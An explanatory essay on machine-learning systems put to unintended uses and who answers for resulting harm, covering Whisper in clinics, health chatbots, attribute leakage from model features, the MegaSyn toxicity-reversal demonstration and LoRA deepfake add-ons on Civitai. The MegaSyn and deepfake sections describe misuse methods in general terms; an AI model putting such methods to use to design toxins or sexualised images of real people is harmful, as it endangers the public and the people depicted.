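# Machine-learning systems put to uses their designers did not intend, and who answers for the harm

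## What it means for a technology to acquire a new stable use

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022 to transcribe and translate speech. By October 2024, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool to write up what doctors and patients say during visits. OpenAI had advised against using the model in "decision-making contexts", where errors can do real damage, and Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke.

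Machine learning gives people unusual room to use a tool for purposes its makers did not have in mind. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in example data, so its makers never write out in advance everything it can do. Some unintended uses are one-off experiments. Others settle as people learn them, organisations plan around them, and they stop seeming odd. Philosophers of technology call a settled use a "stability". When an unintended stability injures someone, it is often unclear who should answer for the injury, since the people who built the system may not have wanted the use and the people who adopted it may not have understood the system.

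### Many uses, but not any use

Don Ihde, an American philosopher, founded postphenomenology, a school that studies how people perceive and act through particular devices. He borrowed its central idea from the study of perception. The Necker cube is a line drawing that viewers can see as a box facing either of two ways, and Ihde added another reading, a six-legged insect in a six-sided cell. Each reading is stable once the viewer sees it, and none is more correct than the others. He thought that a technology can likewise have different stable uses in different cultures. For example, Australian gold prospectors left sardine cans behind in New Guinea in the 1930s, and local people wore them on their foreheads as ornaments.

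Ihde's word for this is multistability. Robert Rosenberger, who has done much to develop the idea, insists on both halves of it. Any technology can serve several purposes and mean different things to different people, and any technology also has limits on what it can do or mean. A table will do for dinner, for sleep or for a fencing match, but nobody can boil water with it. Whisper takes in sound and puts out text, so nobody will read an X-ray with it either. (Further training can shift a model's limits, which is one respect in which software differs from furniture.)

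In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) describes a mistake in the way people talk about design. His "designer fallacy" is the belief that a designer can build a technology's purposes and uses into it, as though materials could be shaped at will and use followed from the plan. He likens it to the intentional fallacy, the notion that a text means whatever its author intended, which most literary critics have given up. Edison promoted the phonograph chiefly for office dictation, but the public wanted music. In Ihde's telling, Bell's telephone began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, and the early typewriter as an aid for people who could not see well enough to write by hand, before both came into general use.

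These cases are hand-picked, and many technologies are used roughly as their designers intended. The cases refute the claim that designers' intentions determine how a technology is used, but they do not show that those intentions have little influence. Ihde's further claim that designers cannot predict uses needs separate evidence.

### Why one use comes to dominate

Most technologies have a dominant stability, the use that most people take to be what the thing is for. Rosenberger's best-known example is the public bench. Most people sit on it. People without homes also sleep on it, which works until a city bolts an armrest to the middle. Rosenberger calls changing an object to fit one use better "material tailoring", and here the change also prevents another use. Laws against sleeping in public reinforce the armrest's effect, as do the habits of passengers who have never needed to lie down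 on a station platform and see the armrest only as a place to rest an elbow.

In 2017 the city of Seattle installed eighteen tightly spaced bicycle racks under an overpass where people had been camping, to keep the tents from coming back. The city government deliberately gave the racks this second use, against people with very little power. Critics have accused postphenomenology of watching individual users closely and overlooking institutions, a charge that Longo and Kudina (2026) review and reject in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. The racks support Longo and Kudina's position at least in showing that a use can be dominant because someone has worked to make it so.

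The philosopher Bas de Boer has proposed an explanation for why one of a technology's possible uses prevails over the others. *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, 2025) applies it to ChatGPT. De Boer starts from the psychologist James Gibson's notion of an affordance, which is what an object offers a given user in a given place. A desk offers an adult somewhere to write and a small child somewhere to hide. Place matters because people learn what one does in a courtroom or a café. De Boer adds that the norms of a practice affect what people notice. A microscopist has a sense of what counts as a good observation, so she notices the features of her equipment that help her get one and stops noticing the calendar on the laboratory wall. The individual's concerns also matter. For example, an academic who slept badly may see the office table as a bed.

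The setting in which people use a technology does not completely determine what they do with it. Students in one interview study said they drifted onto social media during lectures even though they fully accepted that they ought to be listening. But the setting does explain why certain uses recur in certain places. Doctors have to write notes, which takes time away from patients, so a program that turns speech into text appeals to them, although Whisper, one such program, was not originally designed specifically for medicine.

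The same reasoning applies to chatbots. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults polled had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching health care was also a reason, particularly for younger adults. A chatbot offers something different to people who have no doctor to call than to people who do.

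### Uses that form during a conversation

Several philosophers now argue that a use for a language model, the system behind a chatbot, takes shape while the person is using it. Hammers and benches, by contrast, exist before anyone finds a second use for them.

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann make a moderate version of the argument. ChatGPT ran on the laptops and phones that people already owned. In earlier applications of OpenAI's language models, the user wrote the beginning of a text and the model continued it. ChatGPT introduced a chat window in 2022, and people brought to it their habits from years of messaging one another, including greetings and thank-yous. On this account, its dominant stabilities depend on what users do in their conversations and on the adjustments that OpenAI's engineers make afterwards. The argument rests on conceptual analysis, without a study of users, and it probably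 overstates the effect of the chat window, since OpenAI had also trained the underlying model to hold a dialogue. The point about engineers' adjustments is still important, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone who uses it, which Edison could not do with the phonographs in people's homes.

Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, considers language models that write and run code on request. In the older picture, people pick among a technology's latent uses, but here a function does not exist until the exchange between user and system produces it. Rost imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet. The system adds a slider to show the plants in different seasons, then a note that the pond may need a filter, then an offer to share the drawing with a friend. The blank page has become a simulator and then a means of communication, without the user choosing either from a menu.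 Rost calls this "generative" multistability.

The garden is a thought experiment, and Rost allows that each of these stabilities may dissolve as the interaction goes on. That stretches the word "stability", since a function that lasts an afternoon has not settled into anything. Longo and Kudina describe how a passing use could become a stable one. They look at people who ask a chatbot to describe them, then edit the description, share it and see how others react. Through this process, they argue, private uses "sediment" into shared standards. If they are right, no complete list of uses exists at release for a developer to inspect, but the uses that catch on become visible later, when many people have the same habit.

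Answering health questions is a good candidate for a new stable use of chatbots. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that Americans use chatbots to help make their own diagnoses and to understand lab results, and that nearly all of those who use them for health find the information helpful. People have good reason to come back when they find an answer helpful, even though it may be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Health to adults in the United States (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*). CBS News describes it as a dedicated space for sharing medical records in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* OpenAI has materially tailored its product to a use that a large part of the public had already taken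 up, and a company that does this can hardly go on calling the use unintended.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable, forbidden

In disputes about repurposed systems, people tend to conflate unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable and forbidden uses. A use is unintended if it falls outside the purpose for which the developer supplies the system, unforeseen if the developer did not think of it, and unforeseeable if no reasonable developer could have expected it at the time. It is forbidden if someone with the authority to prohibit it, such as the developer, an employer or a legislature, has done so.

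Whisper can illustrate all four. The first case below comes from OpenAI's documentation for the model, which is reproduced in the *Model Card* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other three are invented.

| The one label that applies | What someone does with Whisper | Why the other labels do not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Guesses a speaker's personal traits from a recording | OpenAI thought of this and called it inappropriate, but did not ban it for people who download the model |
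| Unforeseen | Transcribes a birdwatcher's spoken field notes | This is ordinary transcription, easy to predict and allowed; it simply never crossed anyone's mind at OpenAI |
| Unforeseeable | Transcribes rounds of a party game that did not exist in 2022 | This too is permitted transcription, and one engineer had guessed at the game by pure luck |
| Forbidden | Transcribes staff meetings at a firm that bans recording | OpenAI planned for the transcription of meetings; the ban is the employer's |

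The party game is a strained example because a use that nobody could reasonably expect is nearly always one that nobody did expect, except by a lucky guess. But a use that nobody expected may still have been reasonable to expect. A developer that says "we did not foresee this" may not have thought very hard about how its system could be used.

Whether a use is forbidden can also depend on how the user obtained the system. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its paid online service, but that OpenAI only recommends against them for the freely downloadable version. A hospital using the paid service could therefore breach its contract by doing something that would only go against OpenAI's advice if it used the downloaded version. It is easier to establish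 whether a company foresaw a use. Microsoft, which offers Whisper in its own catalogue, warns in *openai-whisper-large* that the model may be able to recognise specific individuals, so it could not later claim to be surprised if someone used the model to identify speakers.

*Unintended by Design*, a paper that traces the phrase "unintended consequences" to the sociologist Robert Merton, argues that people use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The distinctions above suggest how, since people easily hear "unintended" as "unforeseeable", and only the second comes close to an excuse. In *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence*, Redaelli (2025) argues that "unintended consequence" is the wrong description of generative AI's behaviour because that behaviour goes beyond human intention while remaining tied to it. His argument concerns what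 a system produces, such as a sentence in a Whisper transcript that nobody said. It leaves open how to classify what people then do with the system, such as a hospital's decision to rely on Whisper.

### The people involved, and two ways of answering for harm

The medical use of Whisper involves five parties. OpenAI, the developer, trained the model and supplied it to others. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, is a downstream modifier because it trained Whisper further on medical language and built the tool. The clinics and hospitals that adopted the tool are deployers. The clinician who records the visit is the user, and the patient, whose record may contain an invented sentence, is the affected person. Other cases involve fewer parties. When someone asks ChatGPT about her own blood test, she is both user and affected person, and OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

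The parties disagree about what the technology is for. Kyle Powys Whyte, another philosopher in Ihde's tradition, points out that comparing uses of a thing requires holding something constant, which he calls the pivot. If the pivot is Whisper, note-taking in a clinic is a new use in a field where its developer urged caution, but if the pivot is Nabla's tool, note-taking is the intended purpose. Both descriptions are accurate, and each party has an obvious interest in the one that implies someone else made the decisive choice.

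The companies also differ in what they know about errors and how much responsibility they accept. Nabla says that it detects wrongly generated content from clinicians' edits to the notes and from their feedback, which works only if a clinician notices the error. Microsoft lists a compressed version of Whisper with a disclaimer that it "is only an optimization of the base model" and that someone else bears the risk.

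Answering for a harm can mean being morally responsible for it or being legally liable for it. To be morally responsible is to deserve blame, and on most accounts a person deserves blame only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was risking. Liability is a legal duty to compensate. In many countries, an employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A developer that foresaw a dangerous use and published only a mild warning, on the other hand, might deserve blame even though no court would order it to pay. Suppose Whisper adds a drug to a note, the clinician signs without reading, and the patient comes to harm. The clinician's carelessness may be enough to get the patient compensated, but whether OpenAI, Nabla or the hospital also did something wrong is a separate question.

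## How a trained model is turned to a new purpose

People turn a trained model to a new purpose in four main ways, listed here roughly from the least change to the model to the most. They ask it for something new, reuse the features it computes internally, reverse the goal it works towards, or train it further. The four also differ in cost and in the skill they require, which affects who could be responsible for the result. Almost anyone can type a request, but far fewer people can rewrite a drug company's software.

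### Changing only the request

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and in ordinary use only the text changes from one conversation to the next, not the weights. A consoling reply is a likely continuation of a message about a bad break-up, and an explanation is a likely continuation of a page of blood results. Users can therefore turn a general chatbot into a confidant or a medical adviser by writing to it as one. This takes no skill beyond writing and is either free or costs the price of a subscription.

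A user can also write a request once and reuse it. On Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, anyone can create a chatbot by filling in a form about the character. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate roleplay on the site, reproduces the form. Filling it in adds text without changing the underlying model. Companies do much the same when they give a general model standing instructions and sell the result as a tutor or a legal assistant.

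Sometimes even the wording of a question stays the same and only the setting differs. A nursing student revising for an exam and a patient deciding whether to go to hospital might both ask what a high potassium reading means and get the same answer. If the answer leaves out a warning, the student loses a mark, but the patient may be seriously harmed. The developer cannot find this difference by inspecting the model, because it depends on what the person does with the answer.

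Image tools can be misused just as easily. In December 2025 users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour, and notes that people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in photographs into bikinis. In 2017 this kind of abuse required specialised face-swapping models and considerable expertise to run them. As general models improve, a task that once needed a specialist may need only a one-sentence request, so any ranking of the four methods by difficulty holds only for a particular time.

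### Reusing the internal features

People can put a program that can only answer "male" or "female" to other uses by taking the intermediate results it computes before answering, even though asking it for something new won't work.

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) treats a model as two parts in sequence. An encoder, E, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features, z = E(x). A classifier, C, turns the features into a label, so the whole model computes C(E(x)). Training adjusts both parts to produce correct labels, but it does not limit the features to the information the label requires. Song and Shmatikov call it "overlearning" when a model learns to recognise attributes that its task does not require.

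In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to label gender, using photographs from a set of more than 23,000 faces. It was right 90.4% of the time. They then took other photographs, labelled by race, and ran them through the network's encoder, which turns an image into numerical features. A second network, trained to predict race from those features alone, was right 62.2% of the time, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost unrelated in the data, so the second network could not have worked out race from gender.

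Song and Shmatikov also trained gender models on faces of only one race. A second network, trained on labelled examples of all four races, could still use features from those models to identify the race of a new face with an accuracy between 60.8% and 62.0%. Song and Shmatikov suggest that judging gender from a face may require general visual features that also serve for judging race. They found that the early layers of networks trained for the two tasks became similar very soon after training began.

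An accuracy of 62% still means an error on more than a third of faces. Identification is a bigger worry, because the second network could use a gender model trained on pictures of 500 people to name the person 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing.

Reading features leaves the original model unchanged. To build a new model, Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers, attached a fresh classifier and trained the combination on a dataset between 2% and 10% of the original's size. (This involves some further training, so it partly overlaps with the fourth method.) They compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Starting from the gender model made identifying individuals 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate, depending on the amount of data. Starting from a model that guessed the age of people on Twitter made identifying a tweet's author 7 to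 13 points more accurate. For race the gain was under 5 points. In their figures, the model built on medical records did slightly worse than the one trained from scratch at three of the five dataset sizes, although Song and Shmatikov write that the repurposed models always did better.

Repurposing a model this way therefore requires a modest labelled dataset, some computing time and access to the encoder. Someone with ordinary training in machine learning could do it. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple classifiers using ready-made text features often predicted the gender, country or personality type of Reddit commenters better than a naive guess.

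#### Why removing an attribute is hard

An obvious remedy is to train the encoder so that its features do not reveal race or identity, which researchers call censoring. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the features, and the training process adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail while keeping the main label correct. The results below are percentages of correct predictions on five of the seven datasets that Song and Shmatikov used.

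| Main task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | Ordinary features | Censored features | Main task before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 90.4, 90.2 |
| Gender from a face | Which person | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 98.8, 97.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 91.4, 90.8 |
| Age from a tweet | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 76.2, 58.0 |
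| Score from a Yelp review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 57.8, 56.8 |

Censoring reduced the leak in every row of the table but never eliminated it. The reduction was also partly illusory, because features that hide an attribute from the rival network used in training may not hide it from a different one. Song and Shmatikov raised the accuracy on race from 53.3% back to 59.4% by adding a network that partly reconstructed the uncensored features. Stronger censoring mostly damaged the main task. Censoring only the last layer left the earlier layers available for reuse, but censoring an early layer reduced accuracy. In the model trained on 500 people, a moderate setting on the first layer prevented any gain from repurposing but lowered the accuracy on gender by 4.5 points, and a stronger setting lowered it by 45 points. Censoring also needs examples of the attribute it is meant to hide, so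 it cannot protect one that is missing from the training data.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress this information, but their results support a somewhat weaker claim. Their second technique limits how much the features retain about the input as a whole. On the indoor-or-outdoor task, it cut recognition of the exact scene to 2.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the main task stayed at 89.8%. On a task of recognising people in photo albums, however, it reduced accuracy on the main task from 77.3% to 29.6%, and the features still leaked information. Censoring can evidently work for some pairs of task and attribute, but nobody can count on it in advance.

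He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a more exact limit for one family of methods. Suppose a hospital shares features of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Tubes are more common among patients with a collapsed lung. Let p₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and p₀ the share of patients without a tube who do. Suppose also that erasure has worked within each diagnosis, so that patients with and without tubes have the same average features: a for those with a collapsed lung and b for those without. Across both diagnoses, the average is then p₁a + (1 − p₁)b for patients with tubes and p₀a + (1 − p₀)b for patients without, a difference of (p₁ − p₀)(a − b).

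Hiding the tube across the whole population as well requires that difference to be zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, a must equal b, and then a linear method, which adds up weighted features, can no longer detect the collapsed lung. So the hospital has to give up the diagnosis, leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, or accept that the features will reveal something about tubes through the diagnosis. He and colleagues recommend the last option and supply a method for it. On real X-rays, the standard method passed an ordinary privacy check even though tube status remained detectable within each diagnosis.

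#### The features of large models

The networks in the 2019 study were small. More is at stake with large models because organisations now pass the models' features, usually called embeddings, to one another as a product. A hospital might share embeddings instead of scans, partly to save storage and computing.

Embeddings can reveal patients' demographic traits. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five general-purpose brain-scan models, none of them trained to recognise sex. A standard classifier using their embeddings identified the patient's sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the model and dataset, where guessing would give 50%. For chest X-rays, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that after a method of the kind He and colleagues studied had removed everything a linear classifier could use, more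 flexible classifiers could still recover some demographic information.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict patients' recorded race from the features that a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, computes before it writes a summary of a hospital stay. With five equally common groups, guessing would be 20% accurate. Accuracy was about 23% using the features at the last position in the text and about 32% using the average over all positions. The researchers then trained the model to hide race at the last position. This reduced accuracy there to chance, but accuracy using the average stayed at around 32%. A company that checked only the last position could honestly report that it had solved the problem while passing on features that still help predict race.

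An outsider may not need access to the encoder. Song and Shmatikov's method required running new examples through it, but in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated text embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs. Someone who obtained only a database of embeddings could use the translation to infer attributes of the documents behind them.

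However, *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) describes a way of altering images so that one chosen model can use them and others cannot. The chosen model classified up to 72% of the altered images correctly, and the others fewer than 2%. The main test used small pictures in a hundred everyday categories, which are very different from hospital records.

It is also unclear how much the model adds to what the text already reveals. In 2024 researchers reported that they could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal features of a Llama chatbot with an accuracy above 90%, and took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the exercise with a classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters. It did about equally well, and for age both reached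 98%. The users were role-played, and the clues were in what they had written. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), classifiers reading the features of Google's Gemma on another set of conversations mostly scored below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the model adds little, since summaries written by Llama and summaries written by people each revealed recorded race about 30% of the time.

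None of this helps the person whose race or age someone has inferred, but it affects the developer's share of the responsibility. If a word count would have worked as well, the developer's model added little to what the snooper could learn. This argument is weaker for the one-race experiment with faces and for the brain scans, though even there the information was already in the picture. The encoder represents that information in a way that lets a small classifier extract it after training on a few examples.

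### Reversing the objective

Drug-design software typically proposes molecules and scores them, adding points for a predicted effect on the disease and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. This scoring requires some model of what makes a molecule toxic. Someone who changes the scoring to reward toxicity can use the same model to search for poisons.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, tried repurposing its own software, MegaSyn, after an invitation to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be highly toxic. The team did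 not synthesise or test any of them, and published an account in 2022. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, said the work had felt no different from the company's normal business.

The computing cost almost nothing, but the team also owned the program and knew how to change its scoring. A customer who could use MegaSyn only through a restricted online service would find this harder. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thinks many people are capable of it anyway, because everyone in the field knows that software designed to reduce toxicity can also be used to increase it. He considers the demonstration correct and rather obvious.

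He does not think it revealed a serious danger. A prediction based on a molecule's structure covers only part of how a substance behaves, and no model reliably determines whether anyone could make it at a reasonable cost. A weapon must also meet many practical requirements unrelated to toxicity, and he sees little demand for new agents when effective ones already exist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, similarly told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied in effect that a fast supply of candidates could still shorten the process.

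Drug designers have faced the same gap between prediction and product since 2022. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), a review of computational methods against cancer, still lists the difficulty of making the proposed molecules among the field's hard limits. It reports that no molecule designed by generative AI against a new target of the most difficult kind has yet reached patients. The comparison is imperfect because those targets are difficult by definition, but it suggests that 40,000 predictions are much less useful than they sound, even to well-intentioned researchers with laboratories.

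The MegaSyn case shows that reversing a model's objective can be quick and cheap, but not whether doing so brings anyone much closer to a weapon. It also complicates the view that developers should leave dangerous knowledge out of their systems. A drug-design program with no information about toxicity would be harder to misuse in this way, but it would also propose more drugs that harm patients.

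### Training the model further

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer or modifier continues training the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for the new task, as Nabla did when it adapted Whisper to medical language. This requires either downloadable weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so most hobbyists use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. One grid, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The add-on stores two thin grids: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. The two thin grids hold about 131,000 numbers,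 less than 1% as many as W. The add-on is therefore a small file that people can post online, download and load alongside the base model.

Most add-ons are for harmless things such as a drawing style or a fictional character, but they are also the main way to make a general image generator produce pictures of a particular real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and four in five were LoRA add-ons. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

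Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants of two families of downloadable image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that about 2,000 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women. Variants made to depict identifiable people accounted for 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of those for Flux, a newer family released in August 2024. By that December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for depicting real people.

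The count may be too high or too low. Hawkins and colleagues relied on uploaders' tags for the large total and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures, so they could not establish how many of the files people used for sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", while far fewer had an explicit one, possibly because the site's rules discouraged it. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of pictures, since one person may never use a downloaded file while another makes thousands of images with it. But the census covers only public files, so it misses whatever people train and exchange in private.

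Hawkins and colleagues also found that some uploaders reported making an add-on from only 20 pictures of the person, and that one tutorial promised a result in 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end home computer can have. Even so, few people have the skill or inclination to make one. The 34,439 variants, whose downloads run into the millions, came from 2,804 accounts. About half of those accounts had uploaded one variant each, and a single account had uploaded 975.

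### What makes a new use last

That division of labour depends on sharing sites. Without them, only an add-on's maker and perhaps some friends would use it. On a site, people who could not have trained the add-on can find it by name. The sites also provide tools for training add-ons. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 add-ons on the site in 2024.

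An add-on generally works only with the base model it was trained for, or a close relative, so newcomers have good reason to choose the base model that already has the most add-ons and guides. Kamachee and colleagues looked at whether activity around downloadable video generators was concentrated in this way. On Civitai and an archive of its contents, Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of search results for models specialised in sexual material and 41% for other models. Search results are a rough measure of use, but they suggest that a handful of developers supply the base models for most of this activity.

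Tutorials and forums spread the skill. Ding and colleagues describe online communities where experienced members help beginners make deepfakes. The history of these communities suggests that habit helps such a use persist. In February 2018 Reddit closed one that had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepFakes, which combined a library of images with a forum for technical help. They kept their knowledge, their taste for the material and their contact with one another. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025, after a company withdrew an essential service.

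Habit matters even more when nobody transfers a model file. Someone who takes every worry to a chatbot has made it a confidant without altering it, and this use lasts only as long as the person keeps up the routine and the product keeps answering.

Civitai has a "bounty" system in which users offer small sums to people who will fill their requests. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They found that 2,984 were for add-ons, about twice as many as were for finished images. Anyone who obtains an add-on can keep using it to make new images. By September 2024, more than half of each week's requests were for adult material. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 requests to depict real people, including 289 to depict women. Some such requests continued to appear after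 the site banned them.

The average payment was about $6 for adult material and a little over $5 for everything else, and the recorded total was about $27,000. Tips for the tens of thousands of "Celebrity" variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per variant. These sums are too small to explain why people put in the work. Interest in the craft, status among other users and a wish for the images themselves seem likelier motives, although the researchers in these studies did not ask the makers.

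Finished apps bring in more money and take no skill to use. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photograph. Together they had over 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, some of it presumably from people who wanted the apps for other things. Google and Apple each took a share of that revenue. The operators of apps and websites that specialise in undressing people generally say they use generative AI but don't name the model, so a woman who finds such a picture of herself may have no way to learn whose model produced it.

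## How datasets and scores are carried into new purposes

It can be just as hard for people to learn whether their photographs went into a model. A dataset usually passes through several hands before it contributes to a product, and the people who collected it may never deal with the company that sells the product. Organisations can also use a system's scores for decisions that the system's makers did not design them for. A score is a number that the system assigns to a person or a case, such as an estimate of how likely someone is to commit another crime.

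### From collection to product

In 2016 researchers at Duke University released DukeMTMC, a dataset made from video of people on the university's campus. It was a benchmark, or standard test, for programs that follow several people from one camera to another, and its creators had uses such as sport, security and surveillance in mind. Their licence let anyone copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes. Other researchers then used the video's labels to crop out individual people and made DukeMTMC-ReID, which tests whether a program can recognise the same person in separate pictures. The cropping seems to have been fully automatic, so it took far less work than filming and labelling people again, and researchers came to use the cropped version much more than the original.

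Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced what happened to DukeMTMC and two face datasets in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 with about 10 million images for face recognition. Many of its "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, and none of them had agreed to take part. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, uses faces from Yahoo News articles to test whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person.

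The researchers listed papers that cited the three datasets or their best-known derivatives. They counted altered copies, relabeled copies, and models already trained on the data as derivatives. For each dataset, they sampled a fifth of the citing papers, up to 400. Peng recorded which dataset or derivative each of the 946 sampled papers used.

Researchers identified 41 datasets derived from existing ones and judged that 21 of them enabled a new application that could raise ethical concerns. One added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), to help programs recognise people wearing masks during the pandemic. Seven added labels for attributes such as gender, race or "attractiveness".

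Microsoft and the Duke researchers took their datasets down in April 2019, but other people had copies. In their sample of papers from 2020, Peng and colleagues counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC, all but one through a derived dataset. They also counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, including 17 through derived datasets and 26 through trained models. They sampled only a fifth of the papers, so the true total is probably several hundred. Some of that research must have begun before the withdrawal, so the figures do not show how many people knowingly ignored it.

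Microsoft and DukeMTMC's creators did not clearly ask people to stop using the datasets they had withdrawn. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed its data "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. When Tiny Images, another collection, was withdrawn, its creators asked people to stop using it and to delete their copies.

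Even a clear request does not change existing models. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) list the cost of removing personal data from trained models as one obstacle to purpose limitation, the European rule that restricts the reuse of such data.

### What the licences covered

The licences for DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M ruled out commercial use, but a police force is not a business and could have used DukeMTMC without breaking its terms. LFW had no licence. In 2019 a disclaimer appeared on its website that good results on LFW do not make a program fit for commercial purposes, but the disclaimer has no legal force. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their results on LFW, with one maker claiming 99.88% accuracy.

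People kept the non-commercial condition more often when they passed on the pictures than when they passed on models trained on them. All four derived versions of DukeMTMC kept it, as did four of the seven derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M, whose licence from Microsoft had banned sharing derived versions at all. Of 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, three kept the condition, nine had a licence that allows commercial use, and nine had no licence.

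It was unclear whether the ban on commercial use extended to a model trained on the data. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which people asked this about research-only datasets. A representative of PyTorch, a software library that comes with ready-trained models, said its lawyers thought a trained model might differ enough from the data to make commercial use acceptable, but added that there was no official answer. A company that trained its own product on research-only photographs would fairly clearly break the licence, but one that downloaded a model someone else had trained on them would get much the same benefit and probably face no complaint.

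In practice, then, a dataset's original purpose somewhat limits what people do when they download the original files, but barely limits what they do when they start from a trained model. This conflicts with the advice in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that anything derived from research data should stay in research. Peng and colleagues call their evidence on licences preliminary because they could read public repositories and discussions but could not look inside companies.

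Restrictions can also disappear when a programmer builds a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. Some licences written for machine learning forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Only 4.2% of the steps from a model with this type of licence to an application preserved the licence type. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped the model's licence type. By contrast, permissive licences, which allow almost any use, survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time.

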